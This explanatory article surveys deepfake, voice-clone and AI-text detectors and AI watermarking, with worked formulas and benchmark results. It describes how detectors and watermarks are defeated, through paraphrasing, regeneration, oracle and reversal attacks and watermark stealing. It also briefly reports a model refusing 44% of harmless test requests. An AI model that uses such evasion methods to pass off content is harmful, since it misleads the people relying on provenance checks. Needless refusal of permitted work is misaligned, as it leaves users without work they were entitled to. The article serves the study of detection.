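In *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026), an entry in the NTIRE 2026 Deepfake Detection Challenge, training a detector on a varied mix of data instead of single-source datasets raised its ROC-AUC on the validation images from 0.745 to 0.930. The detector trained on the varied mix scored 0.871 on the noisier public test set.

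Yermakov and colleagues recommend varied training data, even though GenD's success may seem to favour the universal approach. When they trained detectors on datasets from different years, the one trained on FaceForensics++ often did better across the benchmarks than one trained on a 2025 dataset, so old fakes were still useful for training. The practical choice is to train on every available type of forgery, old and new, and use methods like GenD's to improve the chances of detecting unknown types.

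### Cloned voices and phone lines

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for fake-speech detectors. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, which banks and other organisations use to recognise callers by voice. The 2019 test has 7,355 genuine clips and 63,882 fake ones. ASVspoof 5, the 2024 edition, replaced studio speech with recordings from many more speakers in varied conditions. It also added newer speech generators, audio compression and attacks designed to fool detectors.

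Voice researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER). Even the probe's 4.78% on the 2019 test would mean far too many false alarms for most call centres. If 100 of 100,000 calls used a cloned voice, the detector would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 4,775 genuine callers. Achieving the EER also requires the right threshold, which is difficult to find without labelled calls from the same phone system.

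Phone lines remove some of the evidence that a voice was cloned. A traditional line samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Many detectors work with 16,000 samples a second and can use frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, but a phone call lacks the upper half of that range and any traces of generation in it. Codecs, the programs that compress speech for calls and streaming, discard more detail. Some newer codecs rebuild the sound with a neural network, which could cause a detector to classify a genuine voice as synthetic. Pagon and colleagues cite the SAFE Challenge, in which detectors did much worse on post-processed audio.

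Detectors' scores on older tests have poorly predicted their performance on audio in circulation. AASIST had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on ASVspoof 2019 but 0.43 on the 2024 recordings that Chandra and colleagues collected. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.91, so the same design could still be trained to detect the newer fakes. Background music still lowered the fine-tuned detectors' accuracy by 17.9% and increased their rate of missed fakes by 26.1%. Accuracy was also 7.2% lower on languages other than English.

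Pagon and colleagues tried their speech probe on English clips from 84 generators in a newer collection, MLAAD. It detected 88.8% on average, but only 39.2% of clips from DeepGram and 52.0% from Microsoft's VibeVoice 1.5B. The test included no genuine speech, so a program that labeled every clip fake would have scored 100%. The test is mainly useful for showing how much detection rates vary between generators.

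### Live calls

A detector on a live call must return a result before the victim acts. Several methods are fast enough. GenD can process 120 frames a second on an A100 chip, four times the usual video-call rate of 30. Harraq and Aldwairi's pulse method needs 160 frames, or just over five seconds of video at 30 frames a second. The open audio detectors in Chandra and colleagues' test worked on four-second clips.

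Checking a call repeatedly makes false alarms harder to avoid. A ten-minute call contains 150 four-second clips. If a detector had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each clip, 78% of genuine calls would trigger at least one. Errors within a call are usually related, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a usable system has to combine evidence over time before it alerts anyone.

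A live call, unlike a recording, also lets the person answering ask the caller to turn sideways or pass a hand in front of their face. These movements may disrupt a face swap, though better generators could learn to handle them. The person answering can also ask a question that only the real person could answer, like the one that stopped the Ferrari impersonation, or call back on a known number. Neither of these checks depends on the quality of the picture or sound.

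### Finding a known person's likeness

A detector can also specialise in one person, an approach that researchers including Hany Farid proposed for world leaders in 2019. The program learns from authentic footage how that person's expressions and head movements go together, then looks for videos that do not match this pattern. This suits face swaps, where the movements belong to an impersonator. It is less suited to lip-syncs that leave most of the real person's movements in place. The method also requires plenty of authentic footage of the person.

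Platforms can instead search for a registered face. YouTube began offering this to creators in its partner programme in 2025. A creator verifies their identity and provides a reference video of their face, and the system looks for possible matches in other people's uploads. A match shows only that someone who looks like the creator appears in the video. The clip may be genuine, so the creator has to review it before asking YouTube to remove it.

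## Detecting machine-written text

A text detector has to rely on slight preferences in word choice that add up over a passage. A generator can leave invisible traces in an image's millions of pixel values, but a 500-word essay contains perhaps 650 tokens, all of them visible. Copied text also carries no trace of the device or program that first produced it, and a person could have written any sentence that a language model writes.

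### Reading the probabilities

Language models favour likely tokens, so a language model should assign high probability to machine-written text. The simplest detectors average the log-probability of the tokens in a passage and classify the passage as AI-written if the average is high. Others use perplexity, which is low when a model can predict the text well. The main weakness of this approach is that human writing can be predictable too.

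*DetectGPT* (2023) compares a passage with altered copies of itself. One model makes slightly rewritten copies, a second model computes the log-probability of the original and of each copy, and the program calculates

d = log p(original) − average log p(copies)

A model's own text tends to be near a local peak of probability, where most small changes make it less likely, so d is positive. For human text, d tends to be close to zero. With invented numbers, a machine-written passage might score −100 and its changed copies −112 on average, so d, the difference, is 12. A human passage might score −140 and its copies −141 on average, so d is 1. The human passage is less probable, but d depends only on how much the changes affect its score.

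On news articles from several models, *DetectGPT* raised the ROC-AUC by more than 0.1 over the best earlier zero-shot method. But it scores the text with the model that wrote it, and a tester may not know which model that was or have access to its probabilities. It is also slow, because it has to score many altered copies of the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids this repeated scoring by examining the probability of each token in its context.

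Binoculars, from 2024, addresses a different problem. If someone asks for a story about beekeepers on Mars, even a machine's text will contain surprising words. Binoculars uses two related models, an observer and a performer, and computes

score = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity

The top of the fraction measures how surprising the actual words are to a model. The bottom measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at the same points in the text, which indicates how much surprise the topic itself creates. A low score suggests machine writing. These numbers are invented:

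| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, ordinary topic | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| AI, strange topic | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Human, ordinary topic | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The AI text on a strange topic would look the most human of the three if judged by perplexity alone. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) used this method with Falcon-7B as the observer and its instruction-tuned version as the performer.

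### Training on matched pairs

The second family of detectors learns from examples. Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network trained on human texts and AI texts that closely match them. As with image detectors, this matching keeps the detector from relying on subject matter to tell the two apart. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written and use them in further training.

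The AI conference NeurIPS (2026) explains that the version of Pangram it used splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window whose probability of containing AI text exceeds 0.75. The score is the share of windows flagged, so people may still have written some of the words in a document that scores 100%.

General-purpose language models can now detect machine-written text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written each of 860 documents. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

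### Results on current models

RAID, a 2024 benchmark, was long the standard test for text detectors, but its AI texts come from models that are now old. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) therefore combined 200 human texts from RAID with 200 new AI texts from recent models. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero classified all 400 correctly. However, a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts as AI on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 200.

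Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on six genres, from novels to restaurant reviews. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's summary of the same title (2025). GPTZero objected that the researchers had read the wrong field in its detector's output. When GPTZero reran the test, it reported 99.5% accuracy for its own detector and 99.1% for Pangram, a difference too small to matter much, especially in a test run by one of the competitors.

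Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors and predated ChatGPT. The AI passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which either followed a basic prompt or imitated a particular author.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Basic AI text missed | Imitative AI text missed | Imitative scientific text missed |
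|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 18% | 29% |

The largest test with a fixed false positive rate is by Desai and colleagues, who used 36,427 documents from 24 datasets. With the false positive rate at about 0.01% on English human-written texts, Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, so the test is not fully independent. Even so, Pangram 4.1 missed 3% of the AI-written texts, much more than the 0.34% that Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report for the previous version on their own data in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*.

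Public test documents might have been in the models' training data, so Desai and colleagues also used 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged as machine-written 0.5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. This rate was higher than on the older documents, but nobody knows for certain whether people wrote all of these articles.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) provides further evidence of a low false positive rate. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, before AI text was expected. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, about 8%. Detectors differ so much that "an AI detector flagged it" means little without the detector's name and version.

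### Short, mixed and reworded texts

A detector has fewer word choices to assess in a short passage. All three commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. NeurIPS measured a similar effect by dividing ten ChatGPT-written papers into smaller windows. Pangram flagged every window at the default length, 91% at about 100 words and 62% at about 50 words. Using smaller windows can show more precisely where AI text appears, but the detector misses more of it.

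Mixed authorship is a harder problem because people disagree about the right answer. Desai and colleagues separate a document's prose from its ideas (its claims, events and organisation). The table shows how often detectors, including the specialised detector ProseLens, correctly identified who wrote the prose in the 860-document sample.

| Prose and ideas | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Pangram 4.1 | ProseLens |
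|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prose, human ideas | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Human prose, AI ideas | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| AI prose, AI ideas | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| AI prose, human ideas | 81.2% | 78.6% | not scored | 48.2% |

Some of the errors in the last row arise because the researchers counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram is designed to ignore such light editing, so the researchers did not score it on these texts.

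Detecting who supplied the ideas is less reliable. When people wrote stories in their own words from an AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-made 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon only 30%.

Some detectors also offer a "mixed" label, and counting it as a positive can raise the false positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates for the label "AI". But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results, and Pangram's was much higher when they included "mixed" labels.

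Labels for individual passages can also be wrong. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a published article with passages openly credited to ChatGPT. Pangram rated the document 93% human and labelled segments containing some of those passages as human with high confidence. In another trial, identical sentences received different labels when the surrounding text changed. These are single cases, but they show why a label for a passage is weaker evidence than a result for a whole document.

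Rewording was once enough to defeat most detectors. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found that automatic paraphrasing cut the ROC-AUC of DetectGPT-style detection from 0.965 to 0.252, far worse than guessing. Training on reworded text helps. A table in *One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, apparently from the company's own research, gives these detection rates for older versions:

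| Detector | Original AI text | Automatically reworded AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% |
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% |
| Pangram, standard training | 100% | 73.1% |
| Pangram, trained on reworded text | 100% | 93.7% |

### Non-native writers and other languages

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) reviews a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%.

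Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. People writing in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary and more familiar constructions, which lowers the perplexity of their text. A later study by Jiang and colleagues found no bias against these writers. Their detectors, built specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly. Schnell argues that the two results are compatible, because a detector developed for one kind of essay can avoid errors that a general-purpose detector makes.

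The 61% figure still appears in debates. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites it as evidence that detectors fail, without mentioning that the test dates from 2023. Newer figures are far lower, but they come from companies that make detectors. Pangram lists a false positive rate of 0.032% on 25,021 texts by non-native writers (about eight false positives), and a rate of 1.1% for GPTZero on 91 texts (one false positive). The second sample is the same size as Liang's and may be the same public set, which developers could have used to improve their detectors. The bias has probably shrunk a great deal, but a large independent test of current detectors would be better evidence.

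Detection results for English do not carry over to other languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of non-English AI texts on a multilingual benchmark, while an open detector caught only 36.3%. Desai and colleagues excluded non-English documents when calculating their false positive rate because they suspected that some were machine translations.

### A limit in principle

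Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that even a perfect detector has a ceiling. Let h(x) be the probability that a human source produces text x, and m(x) the probability that a machine does. The total variation distance between the two sources is

TV = ½ × Σ |m(x) − h(x)|

where the sum covers every possible text. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. Any detector, at any threshold, must satisfy

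true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Drawing the best ROC curve that this allows and measuring the area under it gives

ROC-AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A distance of 0.2 caps the ROC-AUC at 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A distance of 0.9 allows 0.995.

The formula is sound, so the argument depends on the premise that better models bring TV closer to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-2 produced text closer to human web text than smaller versions did. Because they could not compute the true distance, they first reduced the vocabulary to five groups of tokens, which discards most of what a detector would use.

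Newer results make it possible to test the premise, because the inequality also implies that the TV distance is at least the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts with 0.01% false positives, the distance is at least about 0.97 on that kind of material. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but their ordinary prose is still easy to distinguish from human prose. One likely reason is that developers train chatbots towards a consistent style instead of the full variety of human writing. Imitation seems to reduce the distance. For imitative scientific writing, Pangram's results in Epoch AI's test give a lower bound of only about 0.75, though a better detector might show that the distance is larger.

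Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but apply it to several texts at once. If n independent texts all come from the same source, the distance between the two possible collections is roughly

TV_n ≈ 1 − e^(−nI)

for large n, where I is a positive number whenever the human and machine sources differ at all. The distance therefore approaches 1 as texts accumulate. The number of texts needed for a given ROC-AUC grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance for a single text requires about four times as many. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its ROC-AUC from 0.73 to 0.97.

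Whether this reply helps in practice depends on three premises:

- The sources must still differ. If a model matched human writing exactly, more text would reveal nothing.
- There must be enough text. A social media account may have hundreds of posts, while a teacher may have one essay.
- The texts must come from the same source and be largely independent. Sentences in an essay depend on one another, which increases the amount of text needed, and an essay written partly by a student and partly by AI has no single source.

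Schnell adds that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language write differently, and a detector that distinguishes AI text from the average writer's can still fail for a writer whose style is close to a model's. Watermarking would deliberately increase the statistical difference between AI text and human writing.

### When a student or author is accused

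A flag from a well-tested detector can be strong evidence that a long English text contains substantial AI prose. A university checking 50,000 human-written essays would expect about five false flags at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and about 1,900 at the rate Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai. The probability that a particular flag is correct also depends on how common AI prose is among the texts being checked.

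Schnell points out that an accuser must also show that the person used AI and that this use broke a rule. No one can tell from the text alone whether a student took an outline from AI, used a permitted grammar tool or had a model write the whole draft.

In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers rejected 178 of 969 submissions with no ordinary right of appeal. They based 77 of these rejections on a Pangram score of at least 90%, and the rest on a lower score combined with other evidence, such as a missing declaration of AI use. For another 123 papers, they asked the authors for proof of their own work, including a version history from before and after the use of AI.

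The organisers had good evidence that Pangram rarely flags human papers, since none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference scored 50% or higher. They had weaker evidence that a high score meant an author had broken the rules. They tested 12 kinds of AI use on passages from only ten papers, and Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permitted ones. Because this test was so small, it would have been fairer to let all the rejected authors submit a version history.

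Courts may also object when a university relies too heavily on a detector's score. DoNews' automatically written news brief *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026) reports that a New York court overturned Adelphi University's misconduct finding against a student, Orion Newby, in January 2026. The court found that the university had denied him a proper appeal and relied too much on a result from the detector Turnitin.

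Newby had submitted results from other detectors that rated his essay 0% AI. Such results are weaker evidence than they seem, for either side, because detectors often make the same mistakes. In Liang's study, all seven detectors flagged 18 of the human-written essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged only about three.

Goldbach criticizes detectors for giving a number without explaining it. General-purpose models can now supply reasons and quotations, but these do not prove that a classification is correct, because the reasons can be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models existed as evidence that a text was human-written. On AI-written texts based on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument.

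Drafts, notes and version histories are better evidence of how someone produced a text than the finished text alone. A teacher can also ask the student to explain an argument or apply it to a new example. Nerves or a lack of fluency can affect the answers, and a student who understands the essay may still have used AI to write it. But if the assignment was meant to teach the material, the conversation directly tests whether the student learned it.

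## Watermarks hidden in generated content

A watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately adds to generated content, whereas detectors of unmarked text rely on patterns that language models already produce. The developer chooses a secret key, and the generator uses it to make some arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally good words to write. A program with the same key can later test whether the choices in a file match the key. In theory, the developer can calculate this test's false positive rate in advance instead of estimating it from examples.

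### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced one of the simplest methods for text. Each time the language model is about to write a token, the method follows these steps:

1. A program feeds the secret key and the previous token into a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. The program uses this output to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ, for example one half.
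3. It adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. The model turns the scores into probabilities and samples a token as usual.

A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token relative to a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50% and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises to 88%. But if the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99% after "Barack", that probability falls only to 93%, even when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. The watermark is therefore stronger in text where many words would fit than in text where only one does.

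To check a text, a program with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model or the original prompt. If G of the T tokens are green, then

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For text written without the key, z should be close to 0. With γ = 0.5, a passage with 140 green tokens out of 200 has a z of 40/√50, or 5.7. A passage with 35 out of 50 has the same share of green tokens, but its z is only 2.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, so only the longer passage would be flagged. This threshold should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

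At this threshold, the test caught 98.4% of 200-token passages generated by a small model with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing human text it had memorised.

Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography that repeats the name 50 times gains 50 green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each pair of tokens only once solves this problem.

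### SynthID-Text and the quality of marked text

Green lists slightly distort a model's word choices even when averaged over all possible keys. When "Obama" is almost certain to be the next word, it loses probability if it is red but can gain very little if it is green. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, avoids this average distortion through tournament sampling, which is described in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026).

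For a tournament with m rounds, the program draws 2^m candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities. The same word can come up more than once. For each round, a separate key and the few preceding tokens assign every candidate a value of 0 or 1. Candidates meet in pairs, the one with the higher value advances, and ties are settled at random. Suppose that the model has written "The weather was cold and", and the draw for a two-round tournament is "grey", "overcast", "grey", "windy". These values are invented:

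| Candidate | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 0 |
| overcast | 1 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, "overcast" and "windy" each beat "grey". In the second, "overcast" beats "windy", so the model writes "overcast". The values would change if the preceding words were different, and "grey" might win.

The detector recomputes the values of the words in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. When a match pairs two different words, there is a 75% chance that at least one has a value of 1, so the winner's value averages 0.75. When a match pairs a word with itself, the average stays at 0.5 and the match adds no evidence. If the same sequence of preceding tokens has already occurred in the output, the program samples the next token without the watermark. This keeps the probabilities, averaged over all keys, the same as the unmarked model's.

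The best evidence on how watermarks affect text quality comes from Google DeepMind, which served a watermarked model to some Gemini users. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for the unwatermarked model, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic also reports no effect in its internal tests of Claude but gives no figures. Both companies have an interest in this result, and users' ratings could miss a small loss of accuracy. Desyatirikov cites research in which watermarks made models less useful on tasks or worse at following instructions. That research mostly examined green lists, so it does not contradict the SynthID-Text results. Readers probably can't notice SynthID-Text, but there is less evidence about its effect on difficult tasks.

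### Marks in images, sound and video

An image can carry a much stronger signal than a short text, because small changes to many pixels are invisible. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a system in which one neural network, the encoder, adds a mark to a finished image and another, the decoder, checks images for it. The encoder does not depend on how the image was made, so it works with any generator.

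Developers usually train the two networks of such a system together. The encoder hides a message in an image, and a program then damages the image at random, for example by compressing, cropping or resizing it. The decoder tries to recover the message from the damaged copy. Training minimises

loss = λ × (visible change to the image) + (errors in the recovered message)

where λ sets how much invisibility matters compared with reliability. The simulated damage teaches the encoder to put the message where it will survive. The mark may still fail under a kind of damage that was missing from the training.

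The message is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If it has 32 bits, an unmarked image should match about 16 of them by luck. The chance of matching at least 28 is about 1 in 100,000 if each bit behaves like a fair coin toss. The same approach works for sound, where the encoder slightly alters the waveform, and for video, where the decoder can combine evidence from many frames. It works poorly on images in pure black and white, and Young and colleagues note that robust techniques for these are lacking.

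Another approach marks the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. Tree-Ring, a 2023 method, writes a secret pattern into the frequencies of this noise, and the generator then makes an image in the usual way. To check an image, the detector runs the diffusion process in reverse to estimate the starting noise and looks for the pattern. The mark influences the picture's overall composition instead of adding a faint layer to its pixels. Checking is slower than with a decoder and requires access to the generator (Dao, Wu and colleagues, *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, 2026).

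### What survives editing

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated how much editing a strict green-list watermark, which bans red tokens entirely, could withstand. In a 1,000-token text, changing 200 tokens in the most damaging way would leave 600 green tokens and a z-score of 6.3, far above the detection threshold. Removing the watermark from a long text would require changing roughly a quarter of the tokens.

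Recent text watermarks are more fragile. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) describes OpenAI's textGrain, which also steers word choice with a secret key. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, which allows less freedom in word choice. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words changed.

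One reason for this fragility is that textGrain and SynthID-Text compute each token's score from the four preceding tokens, while the original green-list method uses one. A score stays intact only if the token and all the tokens it depends on are unchanged. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, about 56% of scores (0.75²) stay intact with one preceding token but only 24% (0.75⁵) with four. The longer context also makes false alarms from common phrases less likely.

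Rewriting a whole passage damages a text watermark even more. Young and colleagues consider all text watermarks vulnerable to paraphrasing, whether a person or a program does it. Translation has a similar effect.

These results also mean that a watermark is not necessarily a better test than a detector of unmarked text. In Desai and colleagues' test, Pangram 4.1 caught a larger share of fully AI-written texts than the watermark did in OpenAI's tests, and at a false positive rate far below OpenAI's 1%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different texts. However, a watermark points to a particular developer and does not depend on the model having a recognisable style.

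Image watermarks generally survive ordinary handling better than regeneration, in which a generative model rebuilds the picture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested both on the RivaGAN watermark in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. Ordinary distortions removed no more than 3% of the marks, while regeneration removed at least 93%. They suggest that marks that alter what a picture shows, such as those placed in the random noise from which a model generates an image, may hold up better.

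### *Watermarks in the Sand*

Better engineering might be expected to solve the problem eventually. Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that it cannot. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without noticeably reducing the quality of the output. They prove that no watermark is strong if two assumptions hold:

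- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can turn one good response into almost any other.

The proof depends on the detector having a low false positive rate. A prompt such as "write an essay about rivers" has many good responses. Only a small share of them can carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would often flag good essays written without the key. After enough random changes, the marked essay becomes almost a random pick from all the good essays, so it is unlikely to still carry the mark; with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance would be about 1%. The attacker needs neither the key nor the detector, and the result applies to every possible watermark design.

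The researchers also tested the idea on three text and two image watermarks, and removed all five with only a minor loss of quality.

The assumptions are plausible for essays and ordinary pictures. They are less plausible for a long program or a difficult proof, where the attacker may be unable to tell whether a change introduced an error. The second assumption fails for prompts with very few good responses, but those prompts also leave little room for a watermark. The theorem does not guarantee that removal will be easy, although better AI models make it easier to produce changes and to judge their quality.

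The usual reply is that a removable watermark can still be useful. The theorem does not rule out weaker watermarks that resist a limited set of changes. Many people who share AI-made images have no reason to remove the watermark, so it only needs to survive compression and resizing. Developers can also use watermarks to keep AI-made text out of training data, a use that Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention.

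Anthropic also defends watermarks on the grounds that a text is arguably no longer AI-generated once someone has replaced every word. This is reasonable when a person does the rewriting, but it fails when another AI model does. The defence therefore supports using watermarks to label ordinary content, but not relying on them to catch people trying to deceive.

### Marks found where there are none

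The calculated false positive rate can also be wrong. Dao and colleagues found that many methods guarantee this rate only on average over all possible keys, but a company normally uses one key for everything. Suppose that 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a company that picked one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%.

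Some keys wrongly flag genuine content more often than others because genuine content has patterns of its own. If a green list happens to contain many of the words that commonly follow "the", almost any English text will have too many green tokens. The error affects every document checked with that key, so checking more documents does not average it out.

Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each watermark, usually on 10,000 unmarked items per dataset. They set the target false positive rate at 1% and counted a key as bad if its actual rate was above 1.5%. They tested both a threshold calculated from theory and one calibrated on ordinary web text or photos. The table gives the share of bad keys on each watermark's worst dataset, followed by the share of marked items detected.

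| Watermark | Bad keys, calculated threshold | Bad keys, calibrated threshold | Marks found, calculated threshold | Marks found, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 14.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| textGrain | 4.5% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SynthID-Text, simple average | 5.1% | 6.3% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| SynthID-Text, trained detector | not available | 100% | not available | not available |
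| Tree-Ring | 4.8% | 40.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Stable Signature | 11.9% | 26.4% | 100% | 99.9% |
| VideoSeal | 4.3% | 11.7% | 100% | 100% |

Calibration worked when the new content resembled the calibration set, but often made results worse when it did not. The trained SynthID-Text detector had no bad keys on web text similar to its calibration text. On Python code, every key was bad, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. Detectors also deteriorated when calibrated on one year's web text and tested on a later year's, and the trained SynthID-Text detector did so fastest.

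Google may have avoided this failure in practice. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses a version of the trained detector, but they could not confirm this. A company could also calibrate on a much wider range of text. The researchers had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report.

The "stricter threshold" column shows their proposed remedy, running the test at a false positive rate of 0.0025% to achieve 1%. If the average rate over all keys is 0.0025%, at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, since a larger share would push the average higher. The chance of picking a bad key and the chance of a false alarm with a good key then add up to no more than 1%. In the tests, this removed every bad key and reduced detection only slightly on images and 1,000-token texts, but more on short passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of z > 4, with a calculated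 rate of 0.003%, is almost as strict. The remedy cannot be applied to the trained SynthID-Text detector, which has no calculated threshold to tighten.

A false mark can also be deliberate. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or vice versa. Someone who put a company's watermark on a genuine photo could use the company's own detector to discredit the photo. Desyatirikov cites research on "watermark stealing", in which outsiders learn enough from watermarked text to imitate or remove the watermark.

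Even a correctly detected watermark can mislead readers about how much of a text is a person's work. Claude's translation of a person's essay carries a watermark because Claude chose every word, although the ideas and structure are the author's. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If Claude only lightly proofreads a text, the result usually contains too few of Claude's own choices for the watermark to be detected.

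### Who should be able to check

A watermark that only its developer can read is of little use to a teacher or journalist. But if everyone can check files without restriction, someone trying to remove a mark can keep altering a file until the detector no longer finds it, and a forger can keep altering an unmarked file until the detector does find one. Young and colleagues call these "oracle attacks" and recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. Publishing the key would be worse, since anyone who can identify the "green" words that the watermark favors can also write a text full of them.

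OpenAI lets anyone check images and audio on its website. For text, it accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", according to its announcement. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for eligible groups, such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

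Restricted access makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that a company marks its output. Desyatirikov tried to confirm this for Claude by repeatedly asking models to write a long number followed by one of four fruits. An active watermark should have made the choice of fruit depend consistently on the number's last digit. For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as marked, the share of answers naming its most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digit. For Claude Sonnet 5, then unmarked, it varied by 12 points.

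The planned test was still inconclusive because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digits more often than others. Stronger evidence came from Sonnet 5, whose variation rose to 47 points after Anthropic listed it as marked, in a pattern much like Fable's and with no refusals. But Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no effect after Anthropic listed it too, and an unmarked open model had varied by 59 points in the same kind of test. A detector with the key would have given a much clearer answer.

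### Open-weight generators

People who download an open-weight model can skip the step that adds a watermark, so some researchers build the watermark into the model's weights. Stable Signature retrains the last part of an image generator so that every picture it produces contains a fixed string of bits. GaussMark adds a secret pattern of small random changes to a language model's weights, and its detector tests whether a text fits that pattern.

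Watermarks built into a model's weights are harder to switch off, but the owner of a copy can still retrain or modify it. GaussMark's detector also needs the original model. Under Dao and colleagues' stricter threshold, it found 89.4% of marked texts, down from 99.4%. Developers cannot add a mark to copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants unmarked output can use a capable unmarked model as long as one is available.

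### Which companies use watermarks

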